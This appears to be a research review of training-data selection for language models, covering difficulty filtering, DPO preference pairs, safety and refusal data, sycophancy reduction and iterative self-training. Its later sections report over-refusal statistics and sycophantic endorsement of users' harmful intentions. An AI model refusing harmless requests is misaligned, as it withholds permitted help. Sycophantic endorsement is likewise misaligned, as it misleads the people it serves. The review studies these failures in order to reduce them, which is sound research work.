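Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores, including the confidence and variability measures of Swayamdipta and colleagues. On three question-answering datasets, random selection was often the best method. They then trained on 500 of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instruction data. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, training on the 500 examples with the highest variability gave a score of 7.5, compared with 47.4 for random selection.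 With 2,500 examples, the variability method was slightly ahead, at 49.7 against 48.8. Selecting only by difficulty was therefore riskiest when the training set was very small, which is similar to what Swayamdipta and colleagues had found with classifiers.

Pandia and colleagues think the hardest examples cover too little of the original data. They grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how far each selection's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. The larger the difference, the lower the accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations overstate the effect of coverage because they combine selections of different sizes. A selection of 75% of the data will resemble the full dataset more closely than a selection of 1%, and will usually train a better model for other reasons too. The results of choosing one example per cluster are stronger evidence,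 since this method beat random selection in most of the Tülu 3 comparisons. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster brought no further gain.

*H-MSAE* (2026) selected 50,000 of 939,000 Tülu 3 examples using a method that combines coverage with quality. Models of three sizes trained on this subset did better than models trained on a random sample or on the full set.

### Why the results differ

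Verification and difficulty selection address different problems. Verification removes errors, so its value depends on how many there are and how reliably the verifier finds them. Half of the harder attempts in *Terminal-Universe* had failed, and an executable test could detect the failures. Guha and colleagues had answers from a strong model and a verifier that could itself be wrong, so verification offered less potential benefit and a greater risk of harm. The theory by Feng and colleagues similarly predicts that a learner with plenty of data can tolerate some wrong labels without a filter.

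Selecting for difficulty works best when the examples are already known to be sound. Liao and Melero applied the same quality checks to hard and easy examples, and Song and colleagues chose only among successes. Perplexity and IFD, however, rank a mixed pool in which a high score may indicate a difficult example, a garbled one or an unusual format. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that harder programming examples contained more errors, so its quality filter removed many of the hard ones. Selecting for difficulty without verification is likely to raise the share of errors, while verification alone is likely to lower the share of hard examples unless the developer samples hard problems more often, as Tong and colleagues proposed.

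Average scores can also hide a loss on rare cases. Suppose 5% of test questions are of a rare kind, and filtering lowers accuracy on them from 60% to 40%. The average falls by only one point, and a gain of about one point on the other questions would cancel it. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) reports a smaller reversal of this kind, in which a variant of a filter was 2.6 points worse overall but 1.7 points better on hard database queries.

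Splitting the scores helps only if the test has enough rare questions. A test of 1,000 questions would contain 50 of the rare kind in this example, and the difference between two models on those 50 has a standard error of about 10 points. Even a 20-point fall would be barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the benchmarks in these experiments were not built to measure rare cases, so finding no visible loss is weak evidence that filtering did not harm performance on rare cases.

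## Training experiments with preference data

Models learn from preference data by comparing responses, so an example can be hard because the prompt is difficult, because the two responses are almost equally good, or because the model favours the response labelled as worse. Different filters remove different kinds of hard example, which explains part of the disagreement over whether such filtering helps.

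### How a preference pair trains a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

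Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Each of the two terms in $\Delta$ is a response's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made that response more likely. Their difference, $\Delta$, is the implicit reward gap, and the loss falls as it grows. An explicit reward gap is the difference between two responses' scores from a reward model, a judge or people.

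The strength of the update from a pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. This factor is 0.5 when the gap $\Delta$ is 0, about 0.05 when it is 3 and about 0.95 when it is −3, so the pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels have the most influence. This is useful when the labels are right, but a wrong label can cause a large update in the wrong direction.

Filters often keep pairs with a large explicit gap because their labels are more reliable. Suppose each response's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The scores put a pair in the wrong order 36% of the time if one response is truly better by 0.5, but less than 2% of the time if it is better by 3. Deng and colleagues argue that such noise shrinks the parameters a model learns, and they select pairs with large gaps on a measure that combines explicit and implicit rewards. *Data with High and Consistent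 Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that large, consistent gaps reduce the error in estimating a reward model's loss. In its experiments with three open models, filtering for large gaps improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them.

DPO can go wrong when the two responses in a pair are very similar. The loss depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

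Many pipelines also produce large gaps before any filter runs. Xiao, Ye and colleagues write in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the usual practice is to sample several responses to a prompt and pair the highest-reward response with the lowest. If rewards are normally distributed, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.3 with five and 4.7 with 64, so what counts as a "small" gap depends on how many responses a pipeline samples.

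### Evidence for dropping hard pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against hard pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. To measure difficulty by validation loss, they split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and calculated the loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results. A pair is hard by this measure if a model trained on similar data still ranks it wrongly or barely gets it right.

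Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. On UltraFeedback, where the easy set was the half of the pairs with the lowest loss, including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted and shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order of training.

Hard pairs might do harm because many of them have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This test is weak because if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave two thirds wrong. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised the win rate by less than one point. This is better evidence that label errors are not the main cause, though it depends on the reward model being right.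 Label errors probably still explain some of the harm, since hard examples did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in a smaller and cleaner dataset.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard. They estimated that performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% for the one with 14 billion. A developer who filters data once for models of several sizes may therefore discard pairs that the largest model could use.

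The size of the benefit is uncertain. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The length-controlled rate is an estimate adjusted for differences in response length.

| Model and training | Gao: length-controlled | Gao: plain | Pang: length-controlled | Pang: plain |
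|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 3.9% | 5.5% |

In the second test, the method still raised the plain win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned this one less carefully, but the retest is a good reason not to rely on the original gains.

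Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured the difficulty of prompts rather than pairs. They had a model answer each prompt ten times and called the prompt hard if a reward model gave the answers a low average score. For training, they paired the best and worst of five answers. To control for the amount of data, they compared the hardest quarter of prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest.

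A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hard quarter of the prompts, compared with 29.5% when trained on the easier samples. The plain win rates were much further apart, at 18.8% and 32.1%, partly because the model trained on easier prompts wrote responses about 40% longer. The model had scored 18.1% before this training, so the hard prompts still helped, but adding them to the other three quarters slightly lowered the final win rates.

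Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts raised the length-controlled rate to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full dataset and 33.5% for a random 30%. Replacing the preferred responses to the hard prompts with better ones, including some from a much larger model, did not help, so Xiao, Kim and colleagues also blame the limited capacity of the model being trained.

However, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did about equally well with hard and easier prompts, at 34.3% and 34.8% respectively. It has as many parameters as the Tülu model, so capacity in this sense must depend on earlier training as well as size. A low average reward may also reflect the reward model's biases rather than difficulty, although GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the measure in more than 85% of a sample.

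### Evidence for keeping small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite of Selective DPO. They use a preference-trained model to calculate the implicit gap for each pair, then keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. They rank by the signed value, so a gap of −3 ranks below a gap of 0. Their filter therefore keeps pairs on which the scoring model disagrees with the label, as well as pairs whose two responses it scores about equally.

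This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' rule. Validation loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which rises as the implicit gap $\Delta$ falls, so both methods rank pairs by essentially the same quantity, though they calculate it with different models. One keeps the half of the pairs with the highest gaps, and the other keeps the tenth with the lowest.

Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with small gaps by citing the update factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is larger for those pairs. The argument has two weaknesses. They assume that gaps are not negative, but their filter selects negative gaps first. The factor also depends on the gap computed with the model in training, not the scoring model. At the start of DPO, the model in training is identical to the frozen copy, so every pair has a gap of zero and the same factor.

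With DPO, the selected 10% gave length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points above those from a random 10% on four datasets. On a test of 805 questions, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone, though all four are positive. The selection also beat Selective DPO by 1.3 to 3.1 points, but each method could use only 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues had kept 50% and found that keeping too little data hurt performance.

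The results for reward models are more informative because RewardBench compares a model's choices with fixed labels instead of relying on a judge. Qi and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on subtle comparisons between chat responses and on reasoning.

| Training data | Subtle chat: small gaps | Subtle chat: random 10% | Subtle chat: all data | Reasoning: small gaps | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all data |
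|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 71.0% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Compared with random selection, training on small-gap pairs improved performance on subtle chat comparisons for every dataset, by more than 11 points on two of them, but worsened performance on reasoning for three. A filter that keeps only large-gap pairs may therefore remove the pairs that help a model learn fine distinctions, and an average score could easily hide this. The result also complicates the capacity explanation, since this model was smaller than the three Gao and colleagues used to test that explanation.

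### Filtering by the rejected response

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, also prefer small gaps, but for a different reason. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, uses the responses to judge the prompt. They expect an unclear or nonsensical prompt to produce some poor responses and a wide spread of quality.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 20,000 prompts from real users 64 times each. A reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst for each prompt became the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. The filter kept a prompt only if its rejected response was in the top half for both reward and length, and the reward gap between the two responses was in the bottom half. An appendix table reverses the gap condition, but the paper's text and a separate test of the gap alone both support keeping prompts with small gaps.

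Of the 20,000 prompts, 4,538 passed the filter. Training on those gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.8%, compared with 48.4% for training on all 20,000, and responses were slightly shorter on average. The filtered data also did better than unfiltered data at every training-set size that Yu and colleagues tested. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a similar filter raised the win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%, so the benefit of this kind of filtering isn't limited to small models.

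Most of the gain came from filtering on the rejected response rather than on the gap. Without the gap condition, 6,762 prompts passed and the win rate was 57.1%. On HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, the best version of the filter used only the length of the rejected response, so a developer could reproduce it without measuring difficulty. That version kept half of the pairs and raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%.

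Yu and colleagues also tried the filter on 20,000 prompts that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote in the style of unfiltered examples. Filtering by the rejected response's reward and length left 16,261 prompts and raised the win rate from 49.1% to 58.3%. When the model instead imitated prompts that had already passed the filter, filtering the new prompts removed only 6% of them. This raised the win rate from 53.6% to 60.2% but lowered the scores on two other benchmarks. Such large changes from removing so little data suggest that some of the differences are variation between training runs.

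The filter also changed the mix of prompts. GPT-4 rated about 32% of the original prompts as low quality and refused to answer about 12% at least once in three attempts. The filter removed every prompt in both groups. Refusals tend to be short and earn low rewards, so a filter that keeps prompts with long, high-reward rejected responses removes prompts that call for a refusal, even if they are sound. Yu and colleagues also note that the prompts removed for large gaps include specialised technical questions that are not necessarily bad. The filtered model still scored higher on coding and mathematics than the unfiltered one, so losing these questions did no visible harm to its performance in those areas.

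### A comparison with a perfect reward model

The experiments above vary more than difficulty, because pairs with small gaps have more wrong labels, and filters that measure difficulty differently also select different prompts and lengths. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from these factors. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and defined a pair as easy if its two scores were far apart. They then compared easy and hard selections in reward-model, DPO and GRPO training.

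Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially for smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage remained when Wibisono and colleagues added noise to the reward estimates, which matters because no developer has access to the true reward.

If the oracle's scores are correct, even pairs with a small gap are labeled correctly, so label errors are not the only reason that easy pairs work better. Small models may be unable to learn the subtle differences in hard pairs, as Gao and colleagues argue. Response quality could also explain the pattern, because a large gap usually means that the preferred response is very good, the rejected one is very bad, or both. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the gap while keeping the preferred responses the same.

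The finding for GRPO leaves open whether training on hard problems helps in reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that GRPO gains most from the examples that the base model most often fails. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), models trained on mathematics did best with examples of medium difficulty, while training on the hardest group lowered average scores by 1.1 to 11.2 points. Both studies measure difficulty by failure rather than by a reward gap. The effect of hard problems may depend largely on whether the model solves them occasionally or never, since GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails.

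### How the definitions differ

The oracle comparison supports keeping pairs with large explicit gaps, but it doesn't refute every method that keeps pairs with small ones. The table shows how each rule would probably treat two kinds of correctly labeled pairs.

| Rule | Two good, similar responses | One good and one terrible response |
|---|---|---|
| Large explicit gap (Lin; Wibisono) | Discard | Keep |
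| Low validation loss (Gao) | Probably discard | Probably keep |
| Low implicit gap (Qi) | Probably keep | Probably discard |
| High average reward for the prompt (Xiao, Kim) | Keep if other responses are also good | Depends on the other responses |
| Good, long rejected response and small gap (Yu) | Keep if the rejected one is long | Discard |

Yu and colleagues' method keeps prompts for which the worst of 64 responses has a high reward. The average reward for these prompts must be at least as high, so they are mostly easy by Xiao, Kim and colleagues' measure, although the method appears to favour hard examples because it keeps small gaps. The two sets of results seem to conflict, but both support choosing prompts that the model already answers well.

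In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues measure how far the model's current implicit gap falls short of the explicit one. A pair scores highly if one response is clearly better and the model has not yet learned to prefer it. This is a sensible way to look for examples that are hard for the model but probably have the right label, although it still depends on the explicit reward being accurate.

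### Keeping the response but not the comparison

A preference pair that makes a poor comparison can still contain a good response. Pang and colleagues first used three groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs to confirm that DPO works worse when language models give the two responses similar ratings. Next, they applied DPO to the pairs with larger rating gaps, then used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps.

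For Llama 3 8B, this method raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. It also did better than stopping after the easier pairs, so the discarded examples contained something useful. But the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method was also sensitive to the threshold. When Pang and colleagues used fine-tuning for about half of the pairs instead of the closest tenth or so, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO.

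### Judges as the measure of success

Apart from the RewardBench results, most of the evidence on chat models here consists of scores from language-model judges or reward models. Any bias that the filter and the final judge share could therefore inflate the win rate. Gao and colleagues used a reward model called ArmoRM to compare easy and hard data. Yu and colleagues used the same model to build the pairs, filter them and decide when to stop training, although other models judged the final benchmarks.

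When Yu and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with ratings from a large Llama model, the gain in length-controlled win rate shrank from 9.4 points to 4.2. The filter still helped, but its measured benefit depended heavily on which model supplied the rewards. Length control removes one shared bias but leaves others, such as a preference for markdown or a confident tone. People could check for these by comparing responses from the filtered and unfiltered models blind. The prompts would need to include enough borderline cases to show whether the filtered model had lost the ability to make fine distinctions.

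## Borderline cases in safety and honesty training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests partly by training it on examples of refusals. If the data contains only obvious cases, many rules will fit it. For example, if every harmful prompt is about killing people and every harmless one is about cooking or travel, a model could learn to refuse anything that mentions killing. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would distinguish that rule from the right one. Prompts like this are borderline cases, which lie near the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

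There are borderline cases on the other side too, such as a request for propaganda presented as a writing exercise. In honesty training, borderline cases include users who want agreement when they are wrong, and questions with no certain answer, where a confident reply would mislead.

A model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. XSTest, a common test for the second error, called over-refusal, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training that reduces one error often increases the other. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of 2,400 examples. The table shows average error rates over several benchmarks.

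| Training data | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with safe responses | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Alarming but harmless prompts with helpful responses | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

A filter that removes mostly one kind of example could therefore shift a model towards either error.

### How a filter can lose a harmless prompt

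In one example from *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, then agreed to help. Murder scenes are common in crime novels, so the request is probably harmless, although a reviewer might object to very graphic detail.

A developer could use this prompt to teach a model not to refuse novelists. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable pipeline. GPT-4o rewrote 1,000 harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to help, and the filter kept only answers that scored 5 on all three.

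The judge may take off a point for safety if the answer describes the murder vividly, or for willingness if it tones down the violence, and either deduction removes the example. The filter removed 85 of the 1,000 examples. It was reasonable because Wang and colleagues wanted to train on helpful answers, but if DeepSeek-R1 answers a prompt hesitantly, other models may also need training on how to answer it.

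Filtering can also remove a prompt before anyone answers it. For their main dataset, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 41,000 supposedly harmful requests into eight categories of harm, with an "Other" group for the rest. That group included harmless requests and disputed ones, such as political topics that countries treat differently. They excluded all of it because they wanted only requests that people generally agree are harmful.

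Fang and colleagues' pipeline treats the request for a murder scene as one that Llama 3 should have refused. A developer who accepts that classification can discard the example, in which case the model learns nothing from it, or replace the answer with a refusal, which teaches the model to refuse such requests from novelists.

### Revising responses instead of discarding them

Training a model on a new task, even mathematics, can make it less safe. Developers can prevent this by mixing in the model's original safety data, but that data is rarely public. GR-SAP, a method from Fang and colleagues, therefore has the model generate new safety prompts and responses. A guard model then classifies each response as safe or unsafe. Fang and colleagues call a prompt a "difficult" case at the safety boundary if the guard model classifies the response as unsafe. These cases usually make up less than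 10% of the generated data.

One version of the pipeline excluded the difficult cases, and the other revised their responses to be safe. In both versions, safety examples made up a tenth of the training data. The table shows the average share of harmful responses after training on five ordinary tasks.

| Model | No safety data | Difficult cases excluded | Responses revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 4.99% | 0.58% |
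| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 0.55% | 0.50% |

For Llama 3, revision removed most of the harmful responses that remained after exclusion. OLMo 2 was already much safer, so it had little room to improve.

The comparison probably overstates the value of merely keeping the difficult cases. When there were enough of them, Fang and colleagues made them half of the safety examples, more than five times their natural share, so some of the improvement may come from this extra weight. They also measured only harmful responses and accuracy on the ordinary tasks, so a model could refuse harmless requests, such as those from crime novelists, without scoring worse on either measure.

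### A test with and without discarded prompts

Few experiments train models with and without a filter and then test for over-refusal. The closest is *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026), which aimed to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion while still answering ordinary political questions.

For the training data, Qwen3-8B was instructed to refuse each of 40,293 harmful prompts, and a guard model, WildGuard, checked whether it had. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.9%) had no accepted refusal. An ordinary pipeline would silently discard these. Up to four rounds of retries with increasingly strong instructions reduced the number to 79. Another option, which needed less computation, was to give each failed prompt a general-purpose refusal that did not mention its topic.

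Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too many safe prompts. With the retried data, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%, while refusals of harmful political prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8% and unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%.

López-Ávila and colleagues therefore added about 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful responses. They took each response from another dataset or generated it with Qwen3-8B and checked it with WildGuard. The table shows how often the resulting models refused XSTest's safe prompts.

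| Source of the helpful responses | Failed prompts discarded | Failed prompts given a general refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | 15.2% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, checked by WildGuard | 5.2% | 4.4% |

In the first row, discarding the failed prompts was better by 25 of the 250 test prompts. In the second, keeping them was better by two prompts, which could easily be chance. The source of the helpful responses mattered more than whether the failed prompts were kept or discarded. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either keeping or discarding them is better overall.

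In this experiment, the filter discarded only prompts labelled harmful. Keeping those prompts added thousands of refusals to the training data, so a rise in over-refusal would not be surprising. A filter that discards harmless prompts might have the opposite effect, but the experiment did not test one.

The claim that filtering weakens a model's behaviour near the boundary is therefore partly an inference from evidence that filters remove borderline cases and evidence that adding such cases helps. The inference could be wrong, because the discarded cases may be of lower quality than the ones researchers add on purpose.

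### Adding cases near the boundary

The evidence that borderline cases help is fairly strong. López-Ávila and colleagues also turned harmful prompts into pairs on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data reduced refusals of new harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Across 1,539 test prompts of each kind, the model answered 443 more harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 64 responses could do.

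Wang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they added their 915 harmless examples to 1,000 harmful ones. The average score for avoiding over-refusal on XSTest rose from 68.9% to 78.1% across two models, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines wording that a model has learned to associate with refusal, such as "inject" or "execute", which are ordinary terms in database work. Training with 248 harmless examples matched to such triggers balanced safety and usefulness better than training with about 22,000 general instructions.

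Li, Yu and colleagues search for borderline cases automatically. One model rewrites a prompt until Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, labels it unsafe or controversial. A stronger model then judges whether the prompt is actually harmful. The pipeline keeps harmless prompts and returns harmful ones to the first model for revision. Another model writes a response that answers the harmless part and avoids or redirects anything risky. The method therefore keeps prompts that a filter based on Qwen3Guard alone would reject.

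They combined 1,200 of these examples with 1,200 harmful prompts, chosen to cover as many kinds of risk as possible. After training on this small dataset, the Llama model gave unsafe responses to 4.4% of harmful prompts and refused 27.7% of harmless ones. The same model trained on WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples that also covers both sides of the boundary, gave unsafe responses to 10.8% of harmful prompts and refused 28.5% of harmless ones.

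The over-refusal tests behind these averages gave very different results. On XSTest, the model trained on the small dataset refused 34.8% of safe prompts, while the one trained on WildJailbreak refused only 6.4%. But on FalseReject, a set of more difficult harmless prompts, the first model refused 10.5% and the second 48.7%. Li, Yu and colleagues based their rewriting method on the one used to create FalseReject, which may partly explain their low refusal rate on it. A developer who tests for over-refusal with a single benchmark could easily choose the wrong dataset.

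### Selecting examples where refusal breaks down

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, look for the examples on which a reasoning model comes close to refusing but doesn't. They trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations how likely it is to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, this refusal score was high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer. They measured the drop as

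$$\text{misalignment} = I - I',$$

where $I$ is the refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end. A prompt on which the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 has a misalignment of 0.7.

Yin and colleagues trained two models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. The table shows how often harmful prompts still succeeded. JailbreakBench contains direct requests, while the WildJailbreak test used here contains disguised ones.

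| Training data | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the benefit of the full dataset, but the full dataset gave safer results in every column. Yin and colleagues did not include 700 random examples as a baseline, so how they chose the 700 may have mattered little. They found only a small loss of reasoning ability but did not test for over-refusal, so their results can't show whether the model became safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

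### Users who want agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is hard to filter out of personal advice because there is usually no correct answer to check against, and the judge may be sycophantic too. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) had a model imagine three other people affected by the user's situation. The model then judged ten responses from each of their points of view and the user's. In each preference pair, the preferred response was accepted by all four, and the other was vetoed by at least one.

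To see whether this panel mattered, they also trained a model on pairs in which it simply chose the response it preferred. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-8B endorsed the user's actions, among responses that explicitly endorsed or criticised them.

| Version | General advice | Stated intentions to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.6% | 52.3% |
| Trained on its own preferences | 88.9% | 59.2% |
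| Trained on the panel's verdicts | 48.6% | 2.8% |
| Target | 49.6% (human rate) | 0% |

Letting the model pick the better response thus did not reduce sycophancy and may have slightly increased it. The panel greatly reduced sycophancy, but in one set of personal conflicts it also made the model more likely to blame users whom people had judged not at fault.

A panel with a veto can also reject too much. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, the imagined people vetoed every response, leaving nothing to train on. They advise anyone adapting the method to remove the user's vote if it blocks nearly every reply that challenges the user, because training needs those replies. With Qwen3-8B, the panel vetoed challenging and endorsing responses at similar rates in the first round (84% and 85%), although the sample had only 43 challenging responses.

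The study also filtered prompts during testing, using a judge to check whether each response engaged with the user's situation. The researchers dropped a prompt if five attempts failed. Failures included comments on the user's grammar. The researchers told the judge to count harsh criticism and refusals as engagement, so the filter should not have favoured agreement.

Judging from the published percentages and confidence intervals, this filter removed about 25 of the 1,000 test prompts about harmful intentions for the untrained Qwen3-8B, none for the version trained with the panel, and between 270 and 300 for a method that first rewrote the user's message in the third person. It removed almost no general-advice prompts for the first two models. The rewriting method's score on harmful intentions is therefore based on fewer prompts than the other scores, and those prompts may be easier or harder.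 The researchers did not drop any training examples this way.

Questions with uncertain answers pose a similar problem for filters, because some judges reject correct answers more often when they are hedged. If half of the correct answers in a dataset were hedged, a filter with GPT-4o's acceptance rates in the experiment described earlier would reduce the hedged share of correct answers to 44%. A model trained on the filtered data might learn to sound more certain than it should, but the experiment tested only the judge and not a model trained on its selections.

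### The risk of teaching the wrong rule

The best argument for discarding borderline examples is that many may be mislabeled, and a wrong label near the boundary teaches the model the wrong rule. In the murder scene, for example, revising the response to a refusal would make the example look safer but train the model to be needlessly strict.

Bad safety data can do serious harm. When Fang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, into Llama 3's training data, harmful responses rose from 6.3% to 31.6%, which they attribute to low-quality or noisy examples. Strict filtering can also help. Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 examples that a judge had given full marks with 1,000 that averaged 7.7 out of 10. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had a safety rate of 90.3% when trained on the first set and 76.0% when trained on the second. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the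 rates were 93.3% and 83.9%. The comparison did not measure over-refusal, so it supports strict filtering only as a way to reduce unsafe responses.

The same doubt applies to the 8,009 prompts that Qwen3-8B did not refuse at the first attempt. Some may be subtle attempts at manipulation, while others may be ordinary political questions that the generator wrongly labelled harmful. If a quarter were harmless, giving all 8,009 prompts refusals would add about 2,000 wrong examples, which is a lot compared with the 5,000 helpful responses meant to prevent over-refusal. Mistakes occur even in a careful search for borderline cases. An experienced safety reviewer checked 200 of the prompts that Li, Yu and colleagues generated and found that 9% were either clearly harmful or not alarming at all.

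Discarding a doubtful prompt avoids a wrong label, but users will still send similar prompts, and the model will respond with whatever rule it learned from clearer cases. More checking can't settle the label for some prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that whoever deploys the model has to decide where to draw the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information. The developers of a civics tutor and of a campaign-writing tool could reasonably give the same prompt opposite labels. It is therefore sensible to leave such prompts out of a public dataset, but each developer then has to add examples that reflect its own policy.

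## Filtering repeated over several rounds of training

Most of the experiments described so far filter a dataset once and train one model on the result. Many developers repeat this process in a loop, in which a model generates examples, a filter selects some, the model trains on them, and the trained model generates the next set. Researchers call this self-improvement because it is meant to raise a model's performance with little or no new human data. When repeated training on generated data makes a model worse or its outputs much less varied, they call it model collapse. A filter's bias matters more in a loop because it can affect both what the model learns and what it generates for the next round.

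### How a small bias compounds

Suppose that half of a model's outputs are easy examples and half are hard, all are correct, and a filter accepts the easy ones twice as often. Then 67% of the kept examples are easy. If the trained model reproduces this mix exactly, the second round starts with two easy examples for every hard one. The filter doubles that ratio, so 80% of the kept examples are now easy. After $t$ rounds, the ratio of easy to hard is $2^t$ to 1, so 97% are easy after five rounds. Even an acceptance ratio of 1.1 to 1, which a small audit could easily miss, would raise the easy share from 50% to 72% in ten rounds.

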